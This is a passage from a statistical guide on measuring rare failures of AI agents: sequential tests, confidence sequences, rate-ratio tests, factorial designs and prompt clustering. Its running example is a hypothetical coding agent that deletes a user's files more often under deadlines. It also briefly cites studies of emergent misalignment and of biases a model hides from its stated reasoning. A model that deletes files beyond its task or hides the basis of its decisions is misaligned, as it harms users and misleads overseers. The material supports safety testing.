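The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long the test will last. The tenth deletion takes 10,000 trials on average, but it could easily take anywhere from about 4,800 to 17,100. If the true rate were 1 in a million, the average would be 10 million trials, unless the tester used a sampling method that makes failures more frequent. A sensible plan also sets a maximum number of trials. If the test reaches that maximum before the tenth deletion, the ordinary upper bound for the failures seen so far is still valid.

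### Stopping when the results look right

In inverse sampling, the stopping point depends on the data, but the tester sets the stopping rule beforehand and the estimate accounts for it. An ordinary test or interval becomes unreliable when the tester keeps recalculating it and stops as soon as the result is favorable.

Suppose the deadline has no effect, so the coding agent still deletes a file in 1 of 1,000 trials. After each deletion, the developer tests whether the rate is higher than that, at the one-sided 5% level. The result is significant if the first deletion comes within 51 trials, the second within 355 or the third within 818. Each of these has about a 5% chance, and the chance of at least one is 11%. A developer who kept running trials and testing indefinitely would almost certainly get a significant result eventually.

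Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades ago. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* describes a scenario in which ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raised the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each look brought it back to 5%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 5% by ten and requires 0.5% at each look. This is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data, and increasingly so as the number of looks grows, as *SLOACI* (2025) points out.

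Stopping once an estimate seems precise enough can also mislead. A tester who stops when the textbook interval is narrower than some fixed width will stop immediately if the first tests produce no failures, because the interval then has zero width. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) warns that rules based on relative precision can also stop too early, when the estimate happens to be large compared with its measured variance.

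### Deciding between two rates

A tester who only has to choose between two failure rates can use the sequential probability ratio test, an efficient method that Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester picks the two rates and the acceptable risk of each wrong decision, then checks the evidence after every trial and stops when it is strong enough for one of the rates.

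Suppose the developer already knows that the agent deletes a file in 1 of 1,000 trials without a deadline, and wants to know whether a deadline leaves that rate unchanged or doubles it to 2 in 1,000. If both rates were unknown, the developer would have to compare two samples, which takes more failures. The developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has doubled and a 20% risk of missing a real doubling. The test has three steps.

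1. After each trial, calculate how much more probable the results so far are at 2 per 1,000 than at 1. With k deletions in n trials, this likelihood ratio is 2^k · (0.998/0.999)^(n − k).
2. If the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, stop and conclude that the rate is 2 per 1,000.
3. If it falls to 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, stop and conclude that the rate is 1 per 1,000. Otherwise run another trial.

Taking logarithms turns the two thresholds into parallel straight lines on a graph of deletions against trials:

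Conclude 2 per 1,000 if k ≥ 3.99 + 0.001443n

Conclude 1 per 1,000 if k ≤ −2.24 + 0.001443n

| Deletions so far | Conclude 2 per 1,000 if they occur by trial | Conclude 1 per 1,000 if there are no more by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,556 |
| 2 | – | 2,943 |
| 5 | 697 | 5,022 |
| 10 | 4,162 | 8,487 |

The thresholds control the errors because any run that stops at the upper line is at least 16 times as probable if the failure rate is 2 per 1,000 as it is if the rate is 1 per 1,000. About 80% of runs stop at the upper line when the rate is 2 per 1,000, so at most about 80%/16 = 5% do when it is 1 per 1,000.

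This test takes about 4,500 trials on average if the true rate is 1 per 1,000, and 5,400 if it is 2 per 1,000. A fixed-length test with the same risks takes about 9,100. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts Wald's method to check whether a change has made an AI agent worse, gives a cost of $0.01 to $1.00 per trial. At those prices, running 4,000 fewer trials saves $40 to $4,000.

The test saves fewer trials when the true rate is between the two rates the developer specified. At 1.44 deletions per 1,000, it takes about 6,700 trials on average and can take many more. The result can also only be one of those two rates. If the deadline raised the rate to 10 per 1,000, the result would still almost certainly be "2 per 1,000", though the test would end sooner.

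### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants to estimate a rate, rather than choose between two rates, can still check the results after every trial by using a confidence sequence. It gives an interval after each trial, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It divides the total error risk δ among all possible looks, with 6δ/(π²n²) for the look after trial n. These shares add up to δ even if the test never ends. The interval after n trials is the observed rate plus or minus

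√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

This formula works for any quantity between 0 and 1, but it is impractical for rare failures. After 1,000 trials the margin is ±9.5 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±0.1 points would take about 19 million trials. The formula doesn't use the fact that results vary much less when failures are rare.

A better method for rare failures compares likelihoods, as in Wald's test. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a version that replaces Wald's fixed alternative rate with a running estimate from earlier trials.

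1. Give every candidate failure rate q a score of 1.
2. Before each trial, forecast the probability of failure from the earlier results. With k failures in n trials so far, a convenient forecast is (k + ½)/(n + 1).
3. After the trial, multiply each candidate's score by the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result, divided by the probability that q gave to it.
4. The interval consists of all the candidates whose scores are still at most 20.

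If q is the true rate, its expected score stays at 1 however long the test runs, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A false candidate's score eventually grows without limit because the forecasts come to predict the results better than q does.

Confidence sequences let a developer stop testing at any time, but they need much more data to give equally precise estimates. After 1,000 trials with no deletions, the upper limit is 7.0 per 1,000, compared with 3.0 from the rule of three, and reaching 3.0 takes about 2,500 trials without a deletion. Two deletions in 1,000 trials give an interval of 0.03 to 12.3 per 1,000, compared with 0.24 to 7.2 from Clopper–Pearson. A margin of ±20% takes roughly 500 failures instead of 96. Forecasts that start from a realistic guess about the rate can narrow these gaps, but a developer who can commit to a fixed number of trials or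 failures should usually do that. Confidence sequences are most useful when nobody can say in advance when testing will end, or when several people will be watching the results.

They also make it possible to stop at a chosen precision. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents in games with hidden information, stops as soon as the interval's half-width reaches a target. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. Its method gives an upper limit on that probability after every session, and testers can stop when the limit is low enough. The paper suggests collecting some failures before starting the calculation, which makes sense because nearly every failure is new at first. For the coding agent, a low limit would mean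 that further testing was unlikely to turn up new kinds of failure, even if the agent was still deleting files as often as before.

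## Detecting that a condition multiplies the failure rate

To find out whether a deadline doubles the coding agent's deletion rate, the developer can run two equal sets of trials, called arms, one with the deadline and one without, and compare the counts. In the example of Wald's test, the developer already knew the rate without a deadline and needed only a few thousand trials. If both rates are unknown, detecting an increase from 1 to 2 deletions per 1,000 takes about 24,500 trials in each arm.

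This number applies to independent trials with perfect grading. Running each prompt several times usually raises it, while using the same prompts in both arms can lower it. Grading errors can make the ratio look smaller than it is.

### Trials needed for a given ratio

Let p₁ be the failure rate without the condition, p₂ the rate with it, and R = p₂/p₁. If n trials in each arm produce k₁ and k₂ failures, the estimate of R is k₂/k₁. Chance can make this estimate four times too high about as easily as four times too low, so its distribution is skewed. The calculation uses ln(k₂/k₁) because its distribution is roughly symmetric.

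A rate estimated from n trials has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(np), and a small relative error in a rate is an error of the same size in its logarithm. The arms are independent, so their variances add:

Var[ln(k₂/k₁)] ≈ (1 − p₁)/(np₁) + (1 − p₂)/(np₂) = (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 2)/n

The result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if ln(k₂/k₁) is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, ln R has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting ln R equal to 2.80 standard errors and squaring both sides gives

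n ≈ 7.85 × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 2)/(ln R)²

For the deadline, this is 7.85 × (1,000 + 500 − 2)/0.480 ≈ 24,500.

| True ratio | Trials per arm if p₁ is 1 in 1,000 | Expected failures in both arms | Power by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79,500 | 199 | 79% |
| 2 | 24,500 | 73 | 79% |
| 3 | 8,700 | 35 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 22 | 87% |

The last column checks the formula against the exact test described below by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that would be significant. The formula is accurate for small ratios but somewhat overestimates the trials needed for large ones, where the counts are too low for the normal approximation. Detecting a fivefold increase actually takes only about 3,100 trials per arm.

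Gu, Ng and colleagues derived nearly the same formula in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* and checked it with 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. By their formula, detecting a doubling with 90% power in a one-sided 5% test requires 27 expected failures in the arm with the lower rate. The simulated power was 91%. For designs that no formula fits, Card and colleagues recommend simulating the whole experiment. The tester generates thousands of datasets with the assumed rates, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

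### Why the number of failures matters most

Multiplying n by p₁ + p₂ gives the expected number of failures in the two arms together. When failures are rare, this is approximately

7.85 × (1 + R)²/[R · (ln R)²]

Detecting a doubling takes about 73 failures whether the agent fails once in 1,000 trials or once in a million, but the number of trials needed to collect them is inversely proportional to the baseline rate, p₁. Each arm needs about 2,400 trials at a baseline of 1 in 100, about 2.4 million at 1 in 100,000, and about 24 million at 1 in a million.

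A halving is therefore harder to detect than a doubling from the same starting rate. Detecting either takes the same number of failures, but failures occur half as often when testing for a halving. If the developer changes the agent to try to cut deletions from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000, showing that the change worked takes about 49,000 trials per arm.

The formula can also give the smallest ratio that a given number of trials can reliably detect. If the baseline is 1 in 1,000, that ratio is about 2.8 with 10,000 trials per arm and about 1.4 with 100,000. If the tasks in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were independent, a test of that size could reliably detect a ratio of about 1.8. It could easily have missed a 30% difference between the models.

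### The exact conditional test

The formula is useful for planning, but a test of the results shouldn't rely on a normal approximation when one arm has only three failures. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes the usual exact method, which Przyborowski and Wilenski published in 1940. The method treats the total number of failures as fixed and uses only how they divide between the arms.

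Suppose that two arms of equal size have T failures between them. If failures are rare, the counts follow Poisson distributions with means λ₁ = np₁ and λ₂ = np₂. The probability that exactly k of the T failures are in the arm with the condition is then

[e^(−λ₂) · λ₂^k/k!] · [e^(−λ₁) · λ₁^(T − k)/(T − k)!] ÷ [e^(−λ₁ − λ₂) · (λ₁ + λ₂)^T/T!]

The exponentials cancel, leaving a binomial distribution:

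C(T, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(T − k), where q = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) = R/(1 + R)

The probability q that a deletion is in the deadline arm depends only on the ratio of the two failure rates, not on n or on p₁ itself. If the deadline has no effect, q is one half. If the deadline doubles the rate, q is two thirds. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability that tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction.

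Przyborowski and Wilenski's example was a buyer of clover seed who worried about dodder, a weed. A 100-gram sample taken before shipping had no dodder seeds, and a sample taken on arrival had three. If the dodder rate hadn't changed, each of the three seeds was equally likely to be in either sample. The probability that all three would be in the second is 1/8, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25, so the buyer had little evidence that the seed was worse on arrival.

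By the same reasoning, this test can't reach two-sided 5% significance with fewer than six failures in total, however many trials are run. The most uneven split puts all T failures in one arm. If each failure is equally likely to fall in either arm, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)^T, which is the smallest possible two-sided p-value. It is 0.0625 for five failures, which is above 5%, and 0.031 for six.

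| Failures without the condition | Failures with it needed for significance | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 36 | 1.8 |

A developer who doesn't know the baseline rate can fix the total number of deletions in advance instead of the number of trials. The developer alternates trials with and without the deadline and stops at the 72nd deletion. The result is significant if at least 45 of the 72 deletions occurred in trials with the deadline, which happens about 81% of the time if the deadline doubles the deletion rate. If the baseline is 1 in 1,000, the test takes about 24,000 trials per arm on average. If the baseline is lower, the test needs more trials but has the same power.

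The exact test is conservative, meaning it produces fewer false positives than its stated level allows. With five expected failures in each arm and no real effect, it gives a false positive about 2% of the time instead of 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson proposed a less conservative alternative, the E-test. It estimates a common failure rate from the data, then uses that rate to add up the probabilities of all pairs of counts whose standardized difference is at least as large as the observed one. They found that its false-positive rate seldom exceeds the stated level, and only slightly when it does.

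The E-test gives the clover buyer a p-value of 0.088, and it gives 0.041 for four failures against none. The six-failure minimum therefore comes from the exact test rather than from the evidence. The E-test is a reasonable choice when trials are expensive, as long as the developer picks it before seeing the counts. Someone who tries both tests and reports the smaller p-value loses the protection against false positives that either test offers alone.

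### Intervals for the ratio

A confidence interval for the ratio shows how large the effect might be, which a p-value does not. The developer can compute one from the conditional distribution by finding the Clopper–Pearson interval for q, the condition's share of the failures, and converting each limit to a ratio with R = q/(1 − q). For 15 deletions with the deadline and 5 without, the share is 75%, with a 95% interval from 50.9% to 91.3%. The 95% interval for the ratio is therefore 1.04 to 10.6. This result is statistically significant, but it is compatible with both almost no effect and a tenfold increase.

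If failures occur only under the condition, the estimated ratio is infinite, but the interval still has a useful lower limit. With T failures, the lower limit for q is 0.025^(1/T). Six deletions against none give lower limits of 0.54 for q and 1.2 for the ratio. Ten against none raise the lower limit for the ratio to 2.2. The ratio has no upper limit, because the data are compatible with a baseline rate of practically zero. If neither arm has a failure, the interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity.

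The log formula doesn't work when a count is zero. A common fix, which Gu and colleagues use, is to replace the zero with 0.5. For six deletions against none, this gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.67 to 215, which includes 1, but the same result is significant under the exact test. With counts this low, the exact interval is safer to report.

Even exact software can give contradictory answers. In *exactci*, Fay (2026) gives the example of 2 events in 17,877 against 10 in 20,000. The standard function in R gives a significant p-value of 0.042, but its 95% interval includes a ratio of 1. The function computes the p-value by adding the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one, while its interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. Doubling the smaller tail probability, which matches the interval, gives a p-value of 0.061. Fay's package pairs each test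 with an interval that follows the same rule.

### Dividing trials between the arms

When a condition raises the failure rate, running more trials without it than with it can be more efficient than using equal arms. In the log formula, each arm contributes about 1/(np) to the variance, so the arm with fewer failures contributes more. For a fixed total number of trials, the variance is lowest when the ratio of trials without the condition to trials with it is √R. If the true ratio is 4, the most efficient design has twice as many trials without the deadline as with it. This reduces the total from about 10,200 to 9,200, or by 10%. If the true ratio is 2, the reduction is 3%.

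Even the 10% depends on the test. With 9,200 trials in total, the exact test detects a fourfold ratio about 80% of the time if the arms are equal, but only about 76% of the time if the developer runs twice as many trials without the condition as with it. The unequal split reduces the expected number of failures from 23 to 18, which lowers the test's power, so equal arms are a sensible default.

Clinical trials have another reason to consider the √R rule. *A simulation study for comparing testing statistics in response-adaptive randomization* (Gu and Lee, 2010) compared the allocations that maximize power for different tests. Only the allocation for the log ratio always gave more patients the better treatment, which isn't a concern for a developer running trials in a sandbox.

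Unequal arms make much more sense when trials in one arm cost almost nothing. Suppose the developer already has hundreds of thousands of graded trials without a deadline. That arm then adds almost no variance, and about 8,200 new trials with the deadline, a third of the usual number, are enough to detect a doubling. But the old trials must match the new ones in everything except the deadline, or the ratio will also reflect the other differences.

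### Several conditions at once

The developer may suspect that other conditions besides the deadline raise the failure rate, such as an instruction in the system prompt to persist until the task is done, or full access to the user's disk.

One option is to compare each condition with the same set of ordinary trials. If K conditions share one control arm, the control should get about √K times as many trials as each condition, according to *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs*. With four conditions, the control arm is twice as large as each condition's arm, and the total is 10% lower than with five equal arms. A drawback is that chance variation in the control arm affects all four comparisons. If that arm happens to have too few deletions, all four conditions will look dangerous.

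With a factorial design, the developer can test all three conditions using roughly as many trials as it takes to test one. In each trial, the developer flips one coin to decide whether to include the deadline, another for the persistence instruction and a third for the full access. Of 49,000 trials, about 24,500 have the deadline and 24,500 don't, and the same is true of each other condition.

This works well if each condition multiplies the failure rate by the same factor whatever the other conditions are. If it doesn't, the conditions interact, and an average can mislead. Suppose the agent deletes a file in 3 of 1,000 trials when it has both the deadline and the persistence instruction, and in 1 of 1,000 otherwise. The deadline then triples the rate with the persistence instruction and has no effect without it. But across the whole experiment, the rate is 2 per 1,000 with the deadline and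 1 per 1,000 without it, so the deadline appears to double the rate.

To detect an interaction on the ratio scale, the developer compares the deadline's ratio when the persistence instruction is present with its ratio when the instruction is absent. The log of one ratio divided by the other has a variance with four terms, one for each combination of conditions, and each combination has only a quarter of the trials. If the four failure rates are similar, the variance is 4 × 4/(Np) for N trials in total, compared with 2 × 2/(Np) for a single condition. The standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many trials as detecting a single condition's effect of the same size.

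In the example, detecting the threefold interaction takes about 87,000 trials in total, compared with 17,300 for a simple tripling. If the rate with both conditions were 2 per 1,000 instead of 3, it would take about 228,000.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which further increases the required sample size. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect. Its estimate also has twice the standard error, so the interaction is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, and matching the main effect's power takes 4² = 16 times the sample. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for this interaction, and statistically significant estimates of it overstate its true size more than threefold on average. In examples from *Design, analysis and presentation of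 factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required total sample size rises from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction is halved twice.

If the coding agent's interaction were half as large as a doubling on the log scale, the deadline would multiply deletions by about 1.7 without the persistence instruction and 2.4 with it. Detecting this difference would take nearly 800,000 trials, and few developers would change anything as a result. But Gelman's factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If a condition has an effect in only one setting, the interaction is twice as large as the average effect and, by the same reasoning, takes no more trials to detect. These all-or-nothing interactions are the ones worth looking for, and the most dangerous, because a test in the wrong setting would miss the problem completely.

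### Correcting for multiple tests

Someone who tests ten harmless conditions at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction requires each of the ten tests to be significant at the 0.5% level. This raises the constant in the sample size formula from 7.85 to 13.3, and the number of trials per arm needed to detect a doubling from about 24,500 to 41,500. Going from ten conditions to 100 raises that number by only another 40%, to about 58,000. The exact test also needs more failures to reach significance, with a minimum of six for one condition, nine for ten and 12 for 100.

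*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to search through many conditions without running every test to the end. The researchers looked for details that sway a language model's decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions but that it doesn't mention in its reasoning. Another model proposed the details, and the researchers compared decisions with each detail strengthened or removed. They divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of proposals that entered testing and ran the tests in stages.

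Arcuschin and colleagues required very strong evidence to call a detail significant at each early stage, then relaxed the threshold as data accumulated. They also dropped any detail with less than a 1% estimated chance of reaching significance by the end. These two rules saved about a third of the model calls. Across 2,500 loan applications, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

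Rare failures need much larger tests. If the deadline doubles a deletion rate of 1 in 1,000, then 2,500 trials in each arm would produce two or three deletions without the deadline and five with it. That is barely above the minimum number of deletions for one exact test and below the minimum for ten tests. Stopping rules of this kind can still avoid many trials by removing weak candidates early, but the remaining candidates need tens of thousands of trials each.

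### Why significant ratios are often too large

Suppose the developer can run only 5,000 trials per arm, and the deadline doubles the true deletion rate. The expected counts are 5 without the deadline and 10 with it. The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/5 + 1/10) ≈ 0.55, so the observed ratio has to exceed e^(1.96 × 0.55) ≈ 2.9 to be significant. The power to detect the doubling is about 24%.

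The true ratio of 2 is below this test's significance threshold, so an accurate estimate can't be significant. The developer will either get a non-significant result or greatly overestimate the ratio.

| Trials per arm | Power to detect a doubling | Smallest significant ratio | Typical significant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 24,500 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
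| 50,000 | 98% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from the normal approximation, and the last column is the geometric mean of the significant results. The problem is worse with the exact test, which has only 18% power with 5,000 trials per arm. About half of its significant results show a ratio of 5 or more.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. With 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and that significant results start to have the wrong sign when power falls below 10%. On the log scale, the deadline test with 5,000 trials per arm has an exaggeration ratio of 2. Its significant results almost never have the wrong sign, so the developer can trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

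Their main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research suggested that such differences were really well under one percentage point. If the true difference was 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it 25-fold on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Detecting this problem requires a realistic effect size from outside the study, because the p-value doesn't reveal it.

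The outside information is essential because power calculated from an exaggerated ratio is also exaggerated. If the developer finds 15 deletions against 5 and calculates the power for a true ratio of 3, the result is 57%, but the power for the actual ratio of 2 was 24%.

Small pilot tests can likewise exaggerate the ratio, which leaves the main test too small. If a pilot with 1,000 trials per arm happens to produce three deletions in one arm and one in the other, the developer might plan for a threefold ratio and run 8,700 trials per arm. If the true ratio is 2, that test has only 32% power. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, call pilot estimates essentially useless for this purpose. In their example, a pilot with 200 patients suggests that a treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points. If the true gain is 1 point,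 the main study needs 16 times as many patients as the pilot implied.

A better starting point for planning is the smallest ratio that would change a decision. Gelman and Carlin object that researchers who plan this way may choose an effect larger than the real one and run a study that is too small. This objection is strong if the aim is to discover whether an effect exists. It matters less for a safety test, because a developer who would ship the agent even if a deadline raised deletions by 20% doesn't need to detect an increase of that size.

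The exaggeration occurs whenever people act on or publish only significant results, whether or not anyone calculates it. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman says he doesn't typically use these calculations directly because he dislikes summarizing results by statistical significance. Lakens, in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), was surprised by this because the 2014 paper had recommended them so firmly.

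A developer who has already found 15 deletions against 5 can avoid the bias by running a new test, estimating the ratio from the new trials alone, and reporting the estimate whether or not it is significant. The new estimate is then not selected for being large. If the condition truly doubles the failure rate and each arm has 24,500 trials, the estimate will fall between about 1.2 and 3.2 in 95% of such tests.

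## When trials share prompts: design effects

A developer who needs 24,500 trials in each arm will probably write 490 prompts and run each one 50 times, because that is much less work than writing 24,500 prompts. But runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes, so 50 runs of one prompt provide less information than single runs of 50 prompts. Statisticians call a group of correlated trials a cluster. The sample sizes given so far assume that the trials are not clustered.

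### The design effect

Suppose each prompt has its own failure probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p across the population of prompts. The developer draws K prompts at random and runs each one m times. For any given prompt, the runs are independent. The estimated failure rate is the share of all Km trials that fail, and its variance is

Var(p̂) = Var(pᵢ)/K + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Km)

where E means the average over prompts. The first term comes from chance in drawing the prompts, and the second from chance in running them. More runs of the same prompts reduce only the second term.

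The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between prompts. One trial on a random prompt has variance p(1 − p), so

ρ = Var(pᵢ)/[p(1 − p)]

The rest of the variance, (1 − ρ) · p(1 − p), lies within prompts and equals E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. Substituting both into the first formula gives

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/(Km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance of an estimate from Km independent trials. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises that variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965), where a typical cluster was a neighborhood with several survey respondents.

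The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. For m runs of a single prompt, this is m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which rises with m but never reaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, then 10 runs of a prompt are equivalent to 5.3 independent trials, 50 runs to 8.5, and 1,000 runs to 9.9.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In that case ρ is 1/3, so repeating one question any number of times can never give more information than three independent trials. Setting the temperature to zero would raise ρ to 1 in this example, so repeating a question would add no information.

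When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a prompt that has failed once will fail again on its next run. The exact probability is E[pᵢ²]/p, which equals ρ + (1 − ρ)p. A developer can therefore estimate ρ with few extra runs by rerunning the prompts that failed and counting how often they fail again, leaving out the original failures.

### When a few prompts cause all the failures

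Suppose the coding agent's deletions all come from 1% of prompts, perhaps those that ask it to tidy a folder. It deletes a file 10% of the time on these prompts and never on the others. The overall rate is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The variance between prompts is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099, and dividing by 0.001 × 0.999 gives ρ ≈ 0.099.

With 200 prompts and 50 runs of each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.099 ≈ 5.9, so the 10,000 trials estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,700 independent ones would. The expected number of deletions is still 10, but its standard deviation is 7.6 instead of 3.2.

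Clustering also makes a clean run much more likely. A vulnerable prompt gets through 50 runs without a deletion with probability 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005. A randomly drawn prompt therefore does so with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.99005, and all 200 prompts do so with probability

0.99005^200 ≈ 13.5%

For 10,000 independent trials, the probability would be 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.0045%, which is 3,000 times smaller. Nearly all of the 13.5% is the chance that the developer draws no vulnerable prompts (0.99^200 ≈ 13.4%), and running the same prompts more times can't reduce that chance.

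| Prompts × runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of no deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 2,000 × 5 | 1.4 | 7,160 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1.9 | 5,290 | 0.15% |
| 200 × 50 | 5.9 | 1,710 | 13.5% |
| 100 × 100 | 10.8 | 925 | 36.6% |

Sharing prompts across trials also increases the sample sizes needed for estimates and comparisons. With 50 runs per prompt, estimating a failure rate with a margin of ±20% takes about 560 failures instead of 96. If the deadline doubles the number of vulnerable prompts and each arm has its own prompts, detecting the doubling takes about 143,000 trials per arm instead of 24,500. Using the same prompts in both arms can offset some of this increase.

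Clustering adds little variance if the failures are spread fairly evenly across prompts. If half of the prompts failed 0.5 times per 1,000 runs and the other half 1.5 times, ρ would be 0.00025, and the design effect with 50 runs per prompt would be 1.01.

Evidence suggests that real failures are often concentrated in a few prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that the risk of a behavior often comes mostly from the few queries most likely to cause it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 clinical questions. Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors 12% of the time on average. But on several questions the rate was above 60% even when averaged over six ways of using the models, most of which gave them extra information.

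Kaur describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them. For one of those four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful. These counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

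### What a clean run can bound

If none of the coding agent's 10,000 trials fails, applying the rule of three to trials gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is less than a third of the true rate in the example. Applying it to the 200 prompts gives 3/200, or 1.5%, and this bound is valid however the failures are distributed.

The reason is that a prompt gets through m runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is never more than 1 − pᵢ. Averaging over prompts gives limits on the chance of a clean run:

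(1 − p)^(Km) ≤ P(no failures) ≤ (1 − p)^K

The chance of seeing no failures equals the lower limit if every prompt has the same failure probability. It equals the upper limit if each prompt either always fails or never does, because repeated runs then add no information. A developer who doesn't know how failures are distributed has to allow for the upper limit. Setting the upper limit to 5% gives the rule of three, with the number of prompts in place of the number of trials.

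The developer needs outside knowledge to get a tighter upper bound on the failure rate. For example, if the developer knew that no prompt could produce failures more than 10% of the time, the same failure-free run would give an upper bound of 0.15%.

The 0.03% figure is still a valid bound on the average failure rate across the 200 test prompts. For a fixed set of prompts with a given average failure rate, a run with no failures is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, and the rule of three already covers that case. For the wider population of prompts, the bound is 1.5%.

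*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the prompt as the unit of analysis. Narrow fine-tuning had made a language model give misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 responses from 83 prompt clusters. The 95% interval is 21.3% to 34.6%, whereas treating the responses as independent would have given about 25.8% to 29.6%. When Nadaf blocked certain internal patterns during the fine-tuning, none of the 83 clusters produced a misaligned answer, which puts an upper bound of about 3.6% on the remaining rate.

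### Effective sample size and the beta-binomial model

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only an approximate chance of a clean run. The design effect corrects a variance, but the chance of a clean run depends on the whole distribution of failure probabilities. In the coding example, the formula gives 0.999^1,708 ≈ 18.1%, while the true chance is 13.5%.

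The effective sample size can depend on the method used to calculate it. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 rows of data from 500 questions. The formula based on ρ gave an effective sample size of 812, but the variance from resampling whole questions corresponded to 1,290.

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. Its two parameters come from p and ρ:

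α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that one prompt gets through m runs without a failure is then

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)]

Raising this to the power K gives the chance that all K prompts do. For the coding agent, α is about 0.0091 and β about 9.08, so the model gives a 98.3% chance for one prompt and 3.0% for all 200.

This is further from the true 13.5% than the shortcut was, even though the model has the correct p and ρ. The beta distribution includes many prompts with small but real failure rates, so about 1.7% of prompts would fail at least once in 50 runs, compared with 1% in the example. The choice of model therefore affects the upper bound after a clean run:

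| Method | Upper bound after 200 × 50 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent trials | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.099 | 0.086% |
| Effective sample size of 1,708 | 0.18% |
| Rule of three on 200 prompts | 1.5% |

The agent's true rate is 0.1%, so the first two bounds are wrong whenever the test produces no failures. This happens 13.5% of the time, well above the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The beta-binomial model is useful when a test has produced enough failures to check whether the model fits. With no failures, there is nothing to check it against, and ρ has to come from other data. The bound based on prompts is much weaker, but it doesn't assume the beta-binomial model or a value for ρ.

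### How similar repeated runs are

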